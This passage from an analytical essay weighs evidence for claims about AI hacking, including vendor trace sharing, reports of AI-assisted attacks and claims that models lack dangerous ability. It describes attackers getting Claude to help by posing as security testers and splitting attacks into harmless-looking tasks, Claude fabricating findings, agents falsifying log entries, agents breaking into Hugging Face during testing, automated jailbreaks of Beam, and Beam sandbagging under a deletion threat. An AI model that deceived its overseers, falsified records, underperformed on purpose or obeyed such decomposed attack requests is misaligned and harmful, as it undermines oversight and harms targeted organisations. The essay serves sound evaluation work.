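A trace of a successful attack contains the exploit, so publishing it is as dangerous as publishing the exploit. Traces from real work can also contain customers' code and passwords. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts of its incidents to protect the organisations its models broke into. CAISI mentions two further obstacles to publication, commercial secrecy and the use of private tests, whose solutions a trace would reveal.

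Vendors are especially protective of a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed METR to quote only 30 passages, and METR had to paraphrase others. AISI did not have the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for its study of cheating. Reviewers lose evidence when reasoning is hidden or summarised, but they would lose more if the commands the model ran were missing from the record, because models often cheat without writing anything about it.

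These are good reasons not to post every trace online, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from a trusted inspector.

### Ways to share them safely

Inspectors can read the traces on the vendor's premises. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI first gave the inspectors about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. These were chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main shared message channel.

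The fuller records supported a count of roughly 700 agents taking part in the attack. People had previously thought one or two were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also tested whether the records were complete. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the run that had produced each one, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Any inspector with a second, separate record of events can do the same.

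The arrangement still left OpenAI with considerable control. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said every important removal was disclosed in it. METR could not run the main model involved, and it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. METR acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators in affected some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Anthropic later gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and permitted its employees to share confidential information. The Decoder reported that METR also wants investigators to be able to run every model involved.

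Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every trace, but the inspector must choose the sample. As soon as the run ends, the vendor could publish a hash commitment for every trace, including the failures. The inspector would then pick entries at random, and the vendor would have to produce the matching files.

A random sample of traces is good for estimating how often a model cheats, but finding rare and serious behaviour requires searching every trace. If 37% of passes involve cheating, ten randomly chosen passes have about a 99% chance of including at least one that does. But a random 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six that reached real organisations. An inspector would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

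Vendors can also publish individual traces with the sensitive parts removed. Anthropic did this with the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its revised account of the model's behaviour against what the model did.

In a signed log, the recording system adds a digital signature to each entry as it arrives, so anyone can later check that nobody has altered it. But an entry may already be false when it is signed. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained entries that the agents had falsified, although all the cases it found were small and obvious. The recording system therefore has to run where the model can't access it, and reviewers should compare its logs with those from the network and the target machine. Both OpenAI and AISI discovered their incidents through this kind of separate monitoring.

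### What a selected or edited trace is worth

A complete trace of the FreeBSD attack would settle whether anyone helped Mythos Preview during that run. Anthropic would also need to list the earlier runs and their results, because the trace would not show how many had failed or whether an engineer had used those failures to improve the prompt.

The value of an edited trace depends on what the vendor removed. Readers can still follow an attack if the vendor replaces the exploit code with a note describing what was there and how long it was. But deleting a single message from an engineer can make an assisted attack look unaided, and readers may be unable to tell from the remaining text. The vendor should mark every cut, and an outsider who has seen the original should confirm that the cuts don't affect the conclusion. Without that confirmation, the vendor could have produced much the same trace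 whether or not a person had helped, so it is almost no evidence that the model worked alone (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

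## Reports of real attacks that used AI

When spies or criminals use a model in an attack, the vendor's logs of their requests are the closest thing to a record of how they used it. Outsiders seldom see those logs, so they rely on reports by vendors, security firms and governments. These reports can show what no laboratory test can, including how attacks go against real companies, which usually have a security team and real users. AISI's hardest range had neither. Reports can also show that attackers find a model worth using, what they use it for and what damage they do.

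An investigator may be able to prove that an attacker used AI but be unable to tell whether the attack needed it, because nobody runs the same attack again without the model and many failed attempts go unnoticed. A gang that has a chatbot polish its ransom note, for example, would have attacked anyway. Other attackers could have managed without a model, but more slowly or with more people. The difference matters to an official who is considering restricting a model, because the restriction would stop only the attacks that depend on it.

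### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation that it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

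The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Their harness split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and connected Claude to ordinary open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen logins and sorted the stolen data. The human attackers chose the targets and decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, when to use stolen logins and which data to take.

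Anthropic credited Claude with 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At its peak the harness sent thousands of requests, several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. This is good evidence that no person typed or read each request, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage. Anthropic didn't say whether it was counting commands, hours or decisions. In the first of its two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the second, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share would be 1 to 14 percent, mostly below the 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" that Anthropic attributed to people.

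The percentage also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the harness and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

Anthropic admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have logins that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. This admission is easy to believe, as most admissions of weakness are, and it means that a log entry in which Claude reports a break-in doesn't prove that one happened. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" the successful intrusions but didn't explain how.

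### What the critics wanted to see

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise with its report, though security companies usually do. These are details such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and the fingerprints of their files, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Djnn, a security specialist quoted by The Stack, said Anthropic also left out the names of the tools, what data the attackers took and any advice on how to recognise an AI agent in a network. The victims remained anonymous. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the 80% ransomware figure, said that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them.

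Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling", CyberScoop reported. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

Indicators of compromise, such as server addresses, would have let companies confirm the campaign and perhaps discover more victims, but they would not have answered Easterly, because a server address looks the same whether a person or a model used it. Only the prompts and outputs can show what Claude contributed, and Anthropic had this evidence but published hardly any of it. The security firm Volexity had much weaker evidence of AI use when it reported on another group in October 2025. It published indicators but had to infer the use of AI from the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the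 variety of its campaigns. Volexity warned that no single data point could settle whether the group had used AI.

Some critics also pointed to the low success rate, but it can't show whether Claude helped the 2025 attackers, because nobody has published what they achieved before they used it. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a few successes among dozens of targets are at odds with the claim that AI agents have become newly dangerous. But a model can increase the number of victims even if the success rate falls. Suppose a small team without AI attacks three organisations in a month and gets into one, and with a model it attacks 30 and gets into four. Its success rate has fallen from 33% to 13%, but it has four times as many victims.

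### Anthropic's defence and the later evidence

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. The recipients could check the campaign against their own records, but the public can't tell whether they did or what they found. Klein also said the operation still needed a human operator, a more modest claim than those in the headlines.

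Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, which is the closest Anthropic came to a comparison with an attack made without AI. If the estimate is right, Claude saved a lot of labour. But an intelligence service can easily find ten hackers, so even on Anthropic's estimate this attacker could have run the campaign without Claude. The estimate is more worrying because it suggests that smaller groups that can't hire ten people could run a similar campaign with AI.

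The evidence for China's involvement is harder to judge. Klein cited targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, and overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence he couldn't share. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose maker watches for misuse, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice. By September 2026 Anthropic was attributing the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, which is more cautious than its original wording.

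Three later sources repeat Anthropic's account of the campaign and add no independent evidence. Within two weeks of the report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) sent a letter that restated the company's findings and asked it to testify. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* describes a December hearing at which Logan Graham of Anthropic discussed the campaign. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers and their methods, now has an entry on it.

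Later attacks provided better support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company had investigated now worked in the same way. The source is the same, but this time Anthropic included indicators for several cases. It also described a Russian-speaking espionage group that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware, a method Microsoft had reported in July. Microsoft's report makes it more likely that the attacks happened as described, but the account of what Claude did still comes from Anthropic's logs.

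The NCSC has since reported that AI agents are attacking organisations in several sectors. OpenAI's agents also accidentally broke into Hugging Face during testing, and outsiders inspected the records. These cases involve newer models, but they make it much easier to believe that the 2025 attackers automated most of the hands-on work. They don't confirm the 30 targets, the handful of intrusions or the 80 to 90 percent figure.

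### Attacks without AI, and AI without an attack

Siegel and colleagues reached their 80% figure by taking a list of real ransomware attacks and crediting AI with every attack by a group they classed as an AI user. Suppose ten gangs carry out ten attacks each, and eight of the gangs have at some point asked a chatbot for help with anything. This method would give 80% even if AI had played no part in any of the attacks, and 100% once every gang had tried a chatbot.

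The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote in September that AI had "powered" 80.83% of the attacks and that this statistic "isn't theoretical". The decimal places made a loose classification look like a measurement. According to Techzine, MIT's business school gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title when it withdrew the paper. One criticism had been that the paper referred to malware projects that had been inactive for years.

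Beaumont's evidence came from incident responders. As quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he said they consistently find that attackers get in by "the classics", such as stolen logins and unpatched devices. That is a good reason to doubt that AI had introduced new methods, but it doesn't show that the gangs weren't using AI, because a model can also help someone break into an unpatched device. The 80% figure failed because it had no evidence behind it, which Beaumont could show without establishing the true figure.

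On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it described as the first AI-powered ransomware. The program used a freely available model to write new attack scripts as it ran, and selected automatically whether to steal or encrypt files. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

Researchers at New York University had built this one to study what such malware could do, and had uploaded it themselves, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. It doesn't work outside a laboratory, as NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* explains. On 3 September ESET added to its announcement that the researchers had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled PromptLock.

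ESET had been more careful than many of the people who spread the news. Its press release had already called PromptLock a proof of concept. The company still maintains that the samples are the first known AI-powered ransomware, and their university origin doesn't disprove that if the term means a program that encrypts files with a model's help. But a sample shows only what a program is built to do. Evidence that someone has used it in an attack would have to include a victim, a ransom demand or a link to a criminal group.

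### Google's zero-day case

Google reported a stronger case in May 2026. Its threat intelligence group had identified criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI and planned to use in a wide-scale attack. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Techzine noted that it worked only for attackers who already had valid login details. The criminals had also made mistakes that probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

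Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and a patch followed. The patch is good evidence that the flaw was real, for the same reason that AMD's acknowledgement was in 2018. Outsiders can't look up the patch, though, because Google declined to name the tool (Fortune, 2026).

Google inferred the role of AI from the script itself. One clue was a "hallucinated" CVSS severity score, Bonifield reports in The Verge. Analysts normally publish a score once a flaw is known, so a secret flaw shouldn't have one, and a criminal has little reason to make one up. Models often add official-looking details that nobody asked for, so a made-up score is much more likely to appear if a model wrote the script than if a person did.

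The invented score in the script is better evidence that AI wrote the code than that AI found the flaw. A criminal could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a model to write the code, and the script might have contained the same score. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) credits AI with helping in both steps. It adds that Google did not identify the model but did not believe it was its own model, Gemini. If the criminals used another company's service, that company could search its logs for the script and see what they had asked for. If they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be no logs outside their control.

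Google sells both AI and security services, so it benefits from reporting that it caught criminals who used someone else's model. It still worded its claims carefully, writing that it "believes" the criminals used AI and that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. News coverage called this the first "confirmed" case and said Google had "stopped" the exploit.

| Case | Evidence of an attack | Evidence of AI's role | Main gap |
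|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's account of unnamed victims, with indicators shared privately | Anthropic's logs, which it has not published | No outside check of the intrusions or of Claude's share |
| Ransomware paper, 2025 | A list of 2,811 incidents | A label attached to each criminal group | Nothing about AI's part in any single attack |
| PromptLock, 2025 | None | Code that calls a model | No criminal and no victim |
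| Google's zero-day, 2026 | A planned attack using a flaw that now has a patch | Clues in the script | No logs to show who found the flaw |

None of the four includes a measured comparison with an attack made without AI.

### What totals can show

Individual cases can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are, especially when a vendor picks them. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report aren't typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. AI agents carried out or directed most of the hacking operations in the report, but that may not be true of attacks in general. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its most powerful models. Its safeguards may be working, attackers may have had little access to those models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

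The NCSC bases its assessments on a broader range of evidence, which its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* lists as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. It doesn't sell a model either, although it wants organisations to take security more seriously. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency judged that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

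Two NCSC statements from November 2026 seem to conflict. When the review came out on 3 November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. To support the warning, officials cited the surge in flaws that vendors were finding and fixing, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in a single month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

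AI-assisted attacks can become more common without any rise in the total number of attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and the number that involve AI grows from 50 to 200, AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but the total is the same. If the damage is also the same, attackers have changed their tools and the public is no worse off. To show that AI is causing additional harm, an agency would also need to report the total number of attacks and the damage they did.

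The later statement also gives more detail about the attackers' methods. They use agentic offensive frameworks, which are harnesses that security testers originally built to probe their clients' defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent framework at the time was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools offered "no new capability" to a typical attacker. But it also said the frameworks provided "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The agency's evidence therefore supports the claim that AI makes familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, but not the claim that criminals can now do things that were previously impossible. What the best models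 could do in AISI's tests the following week is a separate matter.

Even the size of the rise is uncertain. These frameworks are noisy, meaning that they leave many traces, so investigators will notice a larger share of the attacks that use them than of quiet attacks by skilled people, with or without AI. Victims will also recognise a framework more often once agencies have named it and described its behaviour. The FBI, for example, has issued a warning about Artex. Some of the increase since September could come from better recognition, though the NCSC, which also hears from organisations about their incidents, is better placed than outsiders to allow for that.

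### What to ask of an attack report

Indicators of compromise are the easiest evidence for a company to supply, and without them other organisations can't check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. If publishing them would harm an investigation, the company can share them privately, name a recipient willing to say whether they matched anything, and publish them when the investigation ends.

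Confirmation should come from someone with separate data, so a legislator's letter or a catalogue entry based on the original report doesn't count. A victim is the best source, because it knows whether the attackers got in and what they took. Many victims won't want publicity, but a government agency could confirm, without naming them, that it had spoken to them. A second security firm that has seen the same servers or malware can also help.

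To judge the model's role in an attack, a reader needs logs, or at least an account from an outsider who has read them. METR's inspection at OpenAI shows that such a review is possible even when the raw material is sensitive. An inspector could count how many times a person stepped in, describe what the person decided and explain what any percentage is a percentage of. In the 2025 espionage case, an inspector could also have compared Claude's claims of success with what the victims found. When no vendor has logs, investigators may recover the harness and its records from a server that the attackers used. Otherwise, they should say, as Volexity did, that they are inferring the use of AI from style or speed.

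The hardest part is comparing these attacks with attacks made without AI. In its 2026 report, Anthropic tries to measure what it calls uplift, or how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, by speed, scale and depth. It describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. This is evidence of uplift only if similar criminals without AI take longer to get through similar systems. The most useful comparison is between the same group's attacks before and after it started using a model, based on the number of people involved, hours spent, targets and successful break-ins.

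Whenever a vendor bans a group of attackers, investigators get another chance to compare the group's activity with and without the model. If they keep watching the group's servers and the group slows down or gives up, it probably depended on the model, but if it continues at the same pace with ordinary tools, it probably didn't. Investigators would have to check that the group hadn't switched to another model, since switching has become easier now that capable models are free to download.

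## Claims that a model is not dangerous

A company can suspend a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, so it needs good evidence that a model isn't dangerous before it publishes the weights. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but to prove that it can't, a tester would have to rule out every prompt, harness, budget and course of further training that an attacker might try.

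### Why a capable model can score badly

A better harness or a larger token budget can raise a model's score considerably, so a model may score low only because the tester used a basic harness and a small token budget.

The model may also have refused the task. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company trained its open-weight model Beam to turn down harmful hacking requests, and that Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of them in the company's own test. But a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the skill. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, and it eventually got past Beam's safeguards in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry, including those on hacking. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)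 points out.

Sometimes a fault in the test causes a low score. In some of Reflection's biology tests, the answer template contained a dollar sign that models were supposed to replace. Some models copied it, and the marking program treated their answers as missing. Reflection corrected the error for every model, but a tester who wanted low scores would have had little reason to look for it.

A model can also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it, but Beam is. In one experiment, Reflection told Beam that it would be deleted if it showed advanced knowledge, and Beam gave wrong answers often enough for the company to measure how well a monitor caught them. Reflection describes no such threat in its hacking tests, so this experiment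 isn't evidence that Beam sandbagged those tests.

Vendors have their own reasons not to draw out a model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. A vendor can also get a low score without rigging the test if it stops improving the harness while the score is still low. A vendor seeking a record score would keep improving it.

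### What a run of failures rules out

Even in a sound test, a capable model can fail several times through bad luck. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, it has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of failing *n* independent attempts in a row. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with *n* straight failures is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Unless *n* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

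| Failures without a success | Highest compatible success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 41 | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 31% limit given earlier for ten failures is higher than 26% because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

A model with the highest success rate compatible with *n* straight failures would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next *n* attempts. The test therefore rules out very little if an attacker can make as many attempts as the tester did. To be 95% confident that an attacker with ten attempts has no more than a 5% chance of getting in, an official would need to see the model fail about 584 times in a row.

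The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test, because *p* is the model's success rate with a particular harness, budget and set of targets. If a broken tool makes success impossible, a thousand failures still give a limit of 0.3%, but that limit is valid only for the broken set-up. Repeated attempts to exploit one flaw also don't establish a limit for other flaws.

### Two governments test Kimi K3

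The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which mentions no request from Moonshot or agreement with it. CAISI had also tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and reported that it scored 40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Once a model is on public sale, a government can test it without giving the vendor any say over the results, but the testers have to work with whatever access the public has. AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

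They used ExploitBench, the test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, and with the leading American models. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
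|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% |
| Flaws used to run code of the model's choice | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was clearly behind the American models, succeeding on none of the flaws while they succeeded on about half. Their success makes K3's zero more informative, because if every model had failed, the test might have been too hard or faulty. By the rule of three, K3's true success rate on flaws of this kind could still be as high as 7%.

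K3's success rate may be much higher on other software. It solved 33.3% of tasks in Moonshot's own test, which also requires a model to run code of its choice. Those tasks involve other programs, such as the Linux kernel, and the model gets a hint. Both results can be right, but it would have been wrong to treat the zero as proof that K3 couldn't write complete exploits.

K3's single success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is stronger evidence than the result of zero successes. The true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, but one success was enough for AISI and CAISI to conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has initial access. K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

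Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note two limits of the assessment of K3. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. The practical gap between K3 and its American rivals is therefore smaller than the gap in underlying ability. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is also less certain than the estimates for other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

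In July, AISI said it intended to test K3 the same way it tests other open-weight models once the weights were public. Testers who have the weights can remove the model's refusals and retrain it, just as an attacker could.

### Removing attack material from training

In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability grew during this training, so it removed security-related material from the version it planned to release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, while the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%.

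The test that Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* uses recently disclosed flaws and leaves the software's defences on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts. Maier praises Moonshot for publishing a rare comparison with and without the data, but points out that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone will be able to download.

The effect of the cuts is also uncertain. The four models' scores (90.5%, 81%, 85.7% and K3's 33.3%) correspond to 19, 17, 18 and 7 tasks out of 21, so the test probably contains only 21 tasks. The model solved two fewer after the cuts. If those were the only two tasks on which the versions differed, two equally able versions would show a gap that large, in either direction, half the time.

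Moonshot argues that releasing K3.1 Pro won't extend what attackers can do, because the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check this comparison because Moonshot used its own private test. Even if the comparison is right, the conclusion is doubtful. The maker of a closed model can refuse requests and ban users, so an attacker may get more from a slightly weaker model with no such limits. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in, and Maier doesn't mention any test of how easy that would be.

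### The argument written out as a safety case

A vendor can make a claim of low ability easier to examine by writing out each step between the test results and the conclusion. Nuclear power, aviation and other industries call a document that does this a safety case. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at AISI, wrote a safety case template for AI hacking ability. It is for developers who want to argue that a model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

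The developer begins with a list of possible attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a person with no technical training might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks to represent the attack, usually capture-the-flag tasks, and sets the score at which the model would raise that person to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. Ideally, it sets this score by testing real people at both levels with only internet search. Finally, it tests the model and has to show that the model stayed below the score, that the tasks resemble the real attack, and that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability.

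For each claim, the developer also lists ways it might be wrong. The template treats claims as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities later. For example, if an argument needs five independent claims to be true, and each has a 90% probability, the argument has a 59% chance of holding.

Under the template, developers save work by testing the easiest attacks first, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That assumption is less safe for AI models than for people, who usually learn easy skills before hard ones. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

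### Beam's "Limited" rating

Reflection's November 2026 case for Beam follows much of this pattern. The company rated the model's hacking risk "Limited", based partly on 50 capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular supplied and keeps private. Forty of the tasks test single skills and ten require a long series of steps. Beam worked without human help and could issue up to 1,000 commands per task.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Beam's result | Other models |
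|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 solved | Most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half solved | About half to two thirds solved |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number solved | Between one and six solved |
| Expert | 1 | Not solved | One model solved it |

Reflection concluded that Beam is a capable assistant for routine hacking but can't carry out a difficult attack from start to finish. The results on the easy tasks don't fit that description well, because Beam failed five that most models can do, yet came close to the best score on the hard tasks. Refusals or trouble with a particular tool would explain this pattern better than a lack of skill. Reflection gives refusal rates for some of its biology tests but not for this one. The traces of the five failures would probably show the cause.

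Reflection acknowledges that it hadn't tuned its general-purpose harness for hacking, and that a better one could raise the score materially. It argues that performance falls too steeply from medium to hard tasks for a better harness to change the overall picture. That may be true, but the company could have tested it by having specialists build a hacking harness for Beam.

Irregular also ran its own evaluation, in which Beam's average success rate was between 43% and 60%, depending on the type of task, and it completed none of the long scenarios. Reflection doesn't say how many long scenarios Irregular used. If there were ten, as in Reflection's own set, and Beam tried each one once, its true success rate on them could still be as high as 26%. Irregular judged that the model "in its tested form" did not materially change the threat from hackers. That qualification matters because Beam is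 an open-weight model, which users can modify as soon as they download it.

Reflection's "Limited" risk rating also depends partly on a comparison with other open-weight models, so a model can get the rating by being no more dangerous than its rivals. The comparison is relevant because a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have does little extra harm. But each release raises the baseline for the next. After Moonshot releases a model that solves 81% of its exploit tasks, another company could match it and still call its own model's risk Limited. A series of small increases in danger, each acceptable by this standard, could add up to a large one. Thinking Machines, which made a similar comparison for its open-weight model Inkling, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that such a comparison isn't enough by itself.

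### Training a model towards its worst case

OpenAI tried a more demanding method in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag tasks to make it better at hacking, as an attacker with the weights might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that they also taught the model to use tools and gave it extra help during the tests, such as choosing the best of several answers. Even then, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold for hacking. The result contributed to the decision to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

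A test after further training is stronger evidence of low ability than a test of the model as released, because it allows for what users could do to the model afterwards. It also makes refusals and sandbagging less likely explanations for a low score. But OpenAI did the training itself, so it decided when to stop. Goemans and colleagues note that a nation state may have better training data, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities, than any evaluator. They recommend setting the danger threshold low enough to account for that advantage.

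### When a vendor can't rule an ability out

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was partly about OpenAI's claim that the model could not work independently for long periods. The Midas Project argued that the model's High rating for hacking was enough to require extra safeguards under OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

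Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. By then it already knew which reading would allow the launch, though it may well have intended that reading all along. A vendor can avoid suspicion by settling such questions before it has the test results.

OpenAI has required evidence that a model lacks a hacking ability before it forgoes precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* explains that the company treated the model as having High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that level out. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in its forthcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development until it had suitable safeguards and increased its testing.

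Requiring costly precautions after an inconclusive test gives the vendor a reason to test thoroughly. A vendor that can carry on as normal until someone proves the danger saves money by running a weak test. However, "we cannot rule it out" is also good publicity for a powerful model, so a reader should treat the statement as a reason for caution, not as evidence that the model has the ability.

### What a credible claim of low ability requires

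Skilled outsiders should do the elicitation, with enough time and money to build their own harness and, if the weights will be public, to retrain the model. They should also give the same test to a model known to be good at hacking. If that model fails too, the test can't detect the ability. When the model being tested fails tasks that weaker models can do, the testers should read the traces to find out why.

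The tests should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the report should give the number of remaining refusals. A claim that safeguards reduce the risk is a separate matter and is of little use for a model whose weights anyone can modify.

The vendor should state in advance which score would count as dangerous and how far below it the model must stay. Moonshot's figures suggest that this margin has to be large. K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's test, and about three months later K3.1 Pro, which uses the same base model, scored 81% even after the cuts. If the danger threshold had been ten points above K3's score, K3.1 Pro would have far exceeded it.

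A claim that a model is not dangerous also needs a date, because better harnesses, cheaper computing and new training methods can make an old model more dangerous. OpenAI predicted in its report on *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that its models would soon cross the High threshold for hacking, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The vendor should name the changes that will trigger a new test. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. After an open-weight release, a new test can only warn defenders, so the vendor needs a larger safety margin before releasing the weights.

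## Claims whose evidence is kept secret

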